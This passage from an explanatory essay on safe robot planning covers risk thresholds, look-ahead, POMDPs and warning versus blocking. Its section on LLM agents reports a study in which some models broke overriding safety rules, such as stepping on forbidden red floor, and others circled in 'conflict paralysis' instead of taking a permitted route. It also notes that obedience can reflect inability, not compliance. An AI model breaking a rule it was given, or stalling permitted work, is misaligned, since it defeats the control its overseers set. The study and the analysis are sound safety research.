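A planner therefore needs a rule for states in which it cannot meet the constraint. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agent must stay safe where it can, and maximise its reward within that limit. Elsewhere, it tries to minimise cumulative damage and returns to the safe states if it can. Dennis and colleagues describe a similar rule from their earlier work on autonomous vehicles. They proved that the program carried out a plan it classed as unethical only when it had no ethical one, and that it then chose the least unethical plan available.

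A fallback rule can also help with a question that Alvarez and colleagues leave open, which is how much effort is enough when a robot tries to obey the law and fails. Let P_min be the lowest probability of harm that any available plan can achieve. The designer could require

P(harm) ≤ P_min + ε,

where ε (epsilon) is the extra risk the designer tolerates. Some plan always meets this limit on a finite board. In the example above, P_min is 30%, so a robot that continues its own task has complied, because it could not have done better. If another plan would have cut the risk to 10%, ignoring the person would break the rule unless ε were at least 20 percentage points. With ε = 0, however, the robot has to abandon its task for any reduction in risk, however small.

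Alvarez and colleagues would object that a rule like this no longer implements the First Law, which does not allow a plan that only probably works. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows that absolute moral rules in general have difficulty with risk. A rule that forbids every action with some chance of violating it forbids almost everything, while one that applies only when a violation is certain almost never applies. A threshold between the two can permit each of two actions but forbid doing both. Suppose δ is 5% and the robot makes two decisions, each of which exposes a different person to an independent 4% risk of harm. Either decision alone is acceptable, but the chance that at least one person is harmed is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%, which exceeds δ.

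A constrained MDP avoids this within a single run, because δ applies to the whole policy and the planner divides the permitted risk among its actions. The problem returns over many runs. If the robot makes 20 trips a day with a one-in-10,000 risk of harm on each, the chance of at least one harmful trip in a year is about 52%. The designer has to choose the period that δ covers, and the First Law doesn't specify one.

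The objection is strongest for the protective half of the law. Huemer suggests that zero tolerance might be plausible when a rule forbids something that many actions have no chance of doing. Moving into an occupied cell on a turn-based grid is an example, because the person has already moved and the robot can avoid their cell with certainty. A designer can therefore set δ to zero for collisions and to a higher value for harm that the robot fails to prevent. This gives up Asimov's wording, but it seems more sensible than an absolute rule that the robot often cannot obey.

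### Language models and goals that require breaking a rule

An agent can also face a rule it can obey only by giving up its goal. Potham (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, tested how language models handle this in MiniGrid, a software package for building simple grid worlds. Each model had to reach a green cell on a 4×4 grid with no people. In half the episodes, its instructions also contained one safety rule that overrode every other task.

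The three rules were never to step on red floor, never to pick up the blue key, and always to pick up the yellow ball before opening a door. Potham designed four layouts for each rule. In two of the four, the agent could not reach the goal without breaking the rule, for example because red floor surrounded it. The other two had a permitted route. Six models played each layout ten times with the rule and ten times without it, which makes 1,440 episodes. The table shows how often they obeyed each rule.

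| Model | Red floor | Blue key | Ball before door |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4 mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 30% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash stepped on red floor in all 40 episodes with that rule, even though half of them had a permitted route. The rules also made the models worse at reaching goals when a permitted route existed. In a layout that required only a simple detour around red floor, the average success rate fell from 80% without the rule to 14% with it. Across all layouts with a permitted route, o4 mini still succeeded about 40% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking fell from over 80% to 20%.

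Standing still broke none of the rules, so these agents always had a permitted plan, unlike the robot ten steps from the lava. Their instructions also allowed them to end their turn if they found the task impossible. Many instead went round in circles without making progress, which Potham calls "conflict paralysis".

Some models obeyed a rule only because they lacked the skill to break it. Llama 4 Scout rarely broke the blue-key rule because it was bad at picking things up. The more capable Llama 4 Maverick could pick up the key, and it broke the rule much more often. Potham suggests that the models always obeyed the ball rule because its wording was positive ("always" instead of "never"). But only one rule had positive wording, and an agent must reach and open a door to break it, so lack of skill could explain that result too.

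All six models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so their success rates are out of date. It is still hard to tell whether an agent is obeying a rule or is merely unable to break it. An agent that can't pick up keys may follow a rule by accident, then start breaking it after learning to pick them up.

### Looking one action ahead

Dennis and colleagues' robot ended up on the wrong side of the hole from one of the people because it looked only one action ahead. Looking only one action ahead can also make a robot with momentum break an avoidance constraint. Suppose a robot has a top speed of three cells per turn and can change its speed by at most one each turn. A person is standing still, with eight free cells between them and the robot. Each turn, the planner picks the highest speed that lets the robot avoid the person's cell for as many turns as the planner looks ahead.

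| Turn | One-turn look-ahead: speed | Free cells left | Three-turn look-ahead: speed | Free cells left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Collision | | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | | | 0 | 0 |

The planner with the one-turn look-ahead finds a safe action on each of the first four turns, then hits the person on turn five because it cannot slow below one cell per turn. The collision was already unavoidable after turn three. A two-turn look-ahead would make the same mistake on turn three, since moving three cells and then two still leaves it short of the person.

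Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show this failure in an emergency braking task. Their controller planned five steps ahead, but by the fourth step no amount of braking could prevent a violation. The failure disappeared when the controller planned far enough ahead. Too little training can also cause it. A policy trained for only 50 steps also reached states where it could no longer avoid a violation, and training it for 10,000 steps largely solved the problem.

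The computation needed to look ahead grows quickly with the number of turns. If the robot and the person can each step in four directions or stand still, there are 25 combinations of moves per turn and about 244 million sequences over six turns. On a small board, it takes less computation to work backwards from the harmful states, as a shield does. A 15×15 board with a robot and one person has 50,625 combinations of positions, but a second person raises the number to 11.4 million. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) also defines the unsafe states by working backwards, and shows that a safe policy exists only if the starting state is not among them.

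Once the planner has marked these states, it only needs to look one action ahead. In the braking example, a robot that has just moved v cells needs v(v − 1)/2 free cells to stop. If it moved three cells on turn three, it would have two free cells left but need three, so the planner rejects that move.

### Intent missing from the state

A planner whose state contains only positions ignores what a person's earlier steps reveal about their destination. Suppose, wherever a person is in a corridor, they are equally likely to be heading for lava at the right end or an exit at the left. As in the earlier corridor, each step has a 90% chance of leading towards their destination. Given only their position, the person's next step has a 50% chance of going right. This rises to 82% if their last step went right and to 90% if their last three did. Because earlier steps change the prediction, the process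 is not Markov in position alone.

A planner that assumes each step has a 50% chance of being toward the lava, regardless of where the person is heading, misjudges the danger. For a person three cells from the lava, it puts the chance of walking straight in at 0.5³ = 12.5%. The correct figure is 73% if the person is heading for the lava and 0.1% if they are heading for the exit. The robot is therefore likely to react too weakly in the first case and too strongly in the second.

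Adding the destination to the state makes the process Markov again, but the robot can't observe it. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the planner receives observations that depend on the state instead of the state itself. The planner keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to every possible state. After action a and observation o, it updates the belief:

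new b(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s), summed over all previous states s.

T is the probability of moving from one state to another, and O is the probability of the observation in the new state. The earlier formula for a person who may switch destinations is a special case.

A POMDP planner also chooses actions for what they would reveal. In the earlier example with a fork, one person in three was heading for the lava, a fall cost 10 points and a needless block cost 1. Blocking everyone costs 0.67 points per person on average, and letting everyone pass costs 3.33. Suppose the robot can instead ask people where they are going, which costs 0.2 points for the interruption, and that 5% of the answers are wrong. If it blocks only those who seem to be heading for the lava, the average cost is

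0.2 + (1/3 × 0.05 × 10) + (2/3 × 0.05 × 1) = 0.40.

Asking is the best choice, but an ordinary MDP planner would never ask. Its model has no hidden information, so the answer could not change its plan.

Planning over beliefs takes much more computation. If the planner rounds each probability to the nearest 10%, two possible destinations give 11 possible beliefs, so the 625 combinations of positions on a 5×5 board become 6,875 combinations of positions and beliefs. Ten destinations give 92,378 beliefs and about 58 million combinations. Planners therefore usually approximate. A common shortcut is to assume that the hidden information will be revealed after the next action, but this again removes any reason to ask.

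If a constraint limits the total number of turns a person spends beside lava, the right action also depends on how many such turns there have already been. Lu and Yi add the remaining safety budget to the state, which lets them calculate step by step the probability of exceeding it. Their method rounds up the amount of budget each step uses and rounds down the budget itself, so it may reject a policy that meets the original limit. If no policy passes, the method returns "unresolved", and a robot in front of a moving person would still need a fallback rule.

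### People who step round the robot, give way or ignore it

In the earlier pit example, the person stopped when the robot blocked the way, but on an open grid a person can walk around the robot. Suppose the lava is at (6, 3), the person is at (4, 3) and the robot is between them at (5, 3). If the person is heading for the lava cell, unaware of the danger, they can go up to (4, 4), right to (5, 4) and (6, 4), then down into the lava. A robot that stays where it is delays the fall by only two moves.

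The robot can do better by copying each of the person's moves up or down, which keeps them out of column 5 indefinitely. For example, when the person steps up to (4, 4), the robot steps up to (5, 4). But it can't leave to pursue its own goal until the person gives up, so there is no upper limit on how long the rescue could take. If the person could move diagonally, they would get past the robot in one step and reach the lava in the next.

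The laboratory robots did not have this problem, because their stand-ins stopped or turned away by reflex. The opposite extreme is to treat the person as an adversary who might do anything. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, reject this because the robot would have to keep a very large distance from everyone. They instead assume that people take a "backup action", such as braking, when they cannot otherwise be sure of avoiding an accident.

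Before each action, the shield checks whether the robot and the person would both come to a safe stop if the robot then braked and the person took any of the listed backup actions. If so, the robot goes ahead, and otherwise it brakes immediately. At a simulated junction, the robot crossed first when slight braking by the other driver was enough to avoid a crash, and gave way when the other driver arrived first. The researchers tested the method with simulated drivers and with real people who steered by keyboard.

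The guarantee holds only for people who behave as assumed. Inala and colleagues assume that a driver puts avoiding an accident above everything else, which requires the driver to notice the danger. Someone who hasn't noticed the lava takes no backup action. The assumption is reasonable for avoiding collisions between attentive drivers, but it excludes people who are unaware of the danger and so most need rescuing.

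In Hosseinzadeh and colleagues' model, the robot estimates a hidden variable that is 1 if the person notices the robot and helps to avoid a collision, and 0 if the person is unaware of it or leaves safety to the robot. The robot updates its belief with Bayes' formula. With the researchers' settings, the modelled pedestrian takes the best of five actions about 92% of the time and each of the others about 2%. An action that is best for only one type of person can therefore change the odds by a factor of 46. An action that is best for both types doesn't change the odds, which is one reason the robot, a car, can also flash its headlights and observe the response.

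In the simulation by Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, a pedestrian who kept walking regardless forced the car to stop. Another pedestrian, who cared about safety but had not noticed the car, ran back to the pavement when the headlights came on, and the car drove on. The researchers count this as an improvement in efficiency, but only the car's journey became more efficient. A planner that counted the pedestrian's lost freedom of movement might have stopped the car.

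People also anticipate what a robot will do. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, simulated a person who planned several steps ahead and gave the robot a model of that planning. The robot and the person both took smoother and shorter paths than when the person did not plan ahead. Having the robot look further ahead did not make up for leaving out the person's anticipation. In their scenario, a look-ahead of five steps worked best. With longer look-aheads, the robot strayed further from its shortest path because the person's random movements made distant predictions less accurate.

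Amiri and Hosseinzadeh also tested the planner on a wheeled robot that had to pass a real person while limiting the probability of collision to 5%. When the person ignored the robot, its score for straying from the shortest path was 62% higher than when the person took it into account. The score adds up the squared distance to the goal over time, so the path was not necessarily 62% longer. They consider the amount of computation, which grows with the length of the look-ahead, the main obstacle to wider use.

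### Warning instead of blocking

A robot that can only block people has to reach them first. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, gave a humanoid robot the option of pointing. A second humanoid stood in for a person and walked towards one of two floor locations that served as buttons. One button earned a reward and the other a penalty, and only the first robot had been told which was which. About once a second, the first robot compared five options: staying still, walking to either button, and pointing to either button.

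When the stand-in headed for the wrong button, the robot waved its arms to point out the right one, and the stand-in changed course. The robot did nothing if the stand-in was already heading for the right button. It prevented the mistake without blocking anyone, but its model assumed that the person would always follow the pointing, and the researchers had programmed the stand-in to do so. The results show that a planner can choose between warning and blocking, but not how often people would respond to a warning.

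The choice is sensitive to that assumption. The robot scored each outcome by the stand-in's final distance d, in metres, from the wrong button:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25))).

If the robot stood on the wrong button, the stand-in would stop half a metre away, which scores 0.92. If the robot pointed instead, a stand-in who complied would end up much further away and score almost 1, while one who didn't would reach the wrong button and score 0.08. A planner that maximised the expected score would therefore point only if it expected people to comply more than about 92% of the time. Otherwise it would block the wrong button if it could get there first.

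The experiment also shows a danger of robots that people obey. Vanderelst and Winfield changed one line of code so that the robot preferred bad outcomes for the stand-in. It then pointed to the wrong button whenever the stand-in was heading for the right one.

Warning is most useful when the robot is too far away to block. In the earlier example, a person one step from lava had a 30% chance of falling in, whatever the robot did. If the robot can call out and the person would heed the warning 90% of the time, the risk falls to 3%. A plan can then meet a limit of δ = 5%, but only if the robot gives the warning. No plan can meet δ = 0. A robot could also warn two people at once, or warn one while it blocks the other, which would have helped the laboratory robot that turned back and forth between two stand-ins for people.

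Frequent false alarms would probably teach people to ignore the robot. Warnings can also have unexpected effects. In Hosseinzadeh and colleagues' simulation, a pedestrian who badly misjudged the car's position reacted late to the headlights and ran forward across the road instead of back. A robot that plans to block someone after a warning fails would have to predict which way that person will go.

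### What cells and turns hide

On most of the boards described here, the person moves first, and the robot sees that move before choosing its own. Inala and colleagues make a similar assumption and consider it reasonable if the time steps are short enough. In continuous motion, both move at once, so the robot that copied the person's moves up and down column 5 would have to guess each one. After a wrong guess, the person would be one row ahead, and the robot's only way to block them might be to enter the same cell at the same moment.

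Grid distances can also make a late robot seem on time. A person three columns and three rows from the lava needs six moves on the grid, so by the interception condition a robot five steps from the last safe cell can reach it in time. But a person who walks to the lava in a straight line covers only 4.2 cell lengths. If the robot's route runs along a single row, it is already straight, so the robot still has to cover five cell lengths and arrives too late.

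Cells are also a crude way to measure whether two agents are too close. If cells are half a metre wide, the centres of two agents in neighbouring cells can be anywhere from almost zero to more than a metre apart. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues account for this by adding a margin around the person's predicted position. Larger cells save computation but need a larger margin, which keeps the robot further from people than necessary.

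A robot on a grid fills its whole cell, so nobody can squeeze past. The half-metre stopping distance in Vanderelst and Winfield's trials had a similar effect because it let the robot block a circle a metre across, although a person who wanted to get past would not have to keep that distance.
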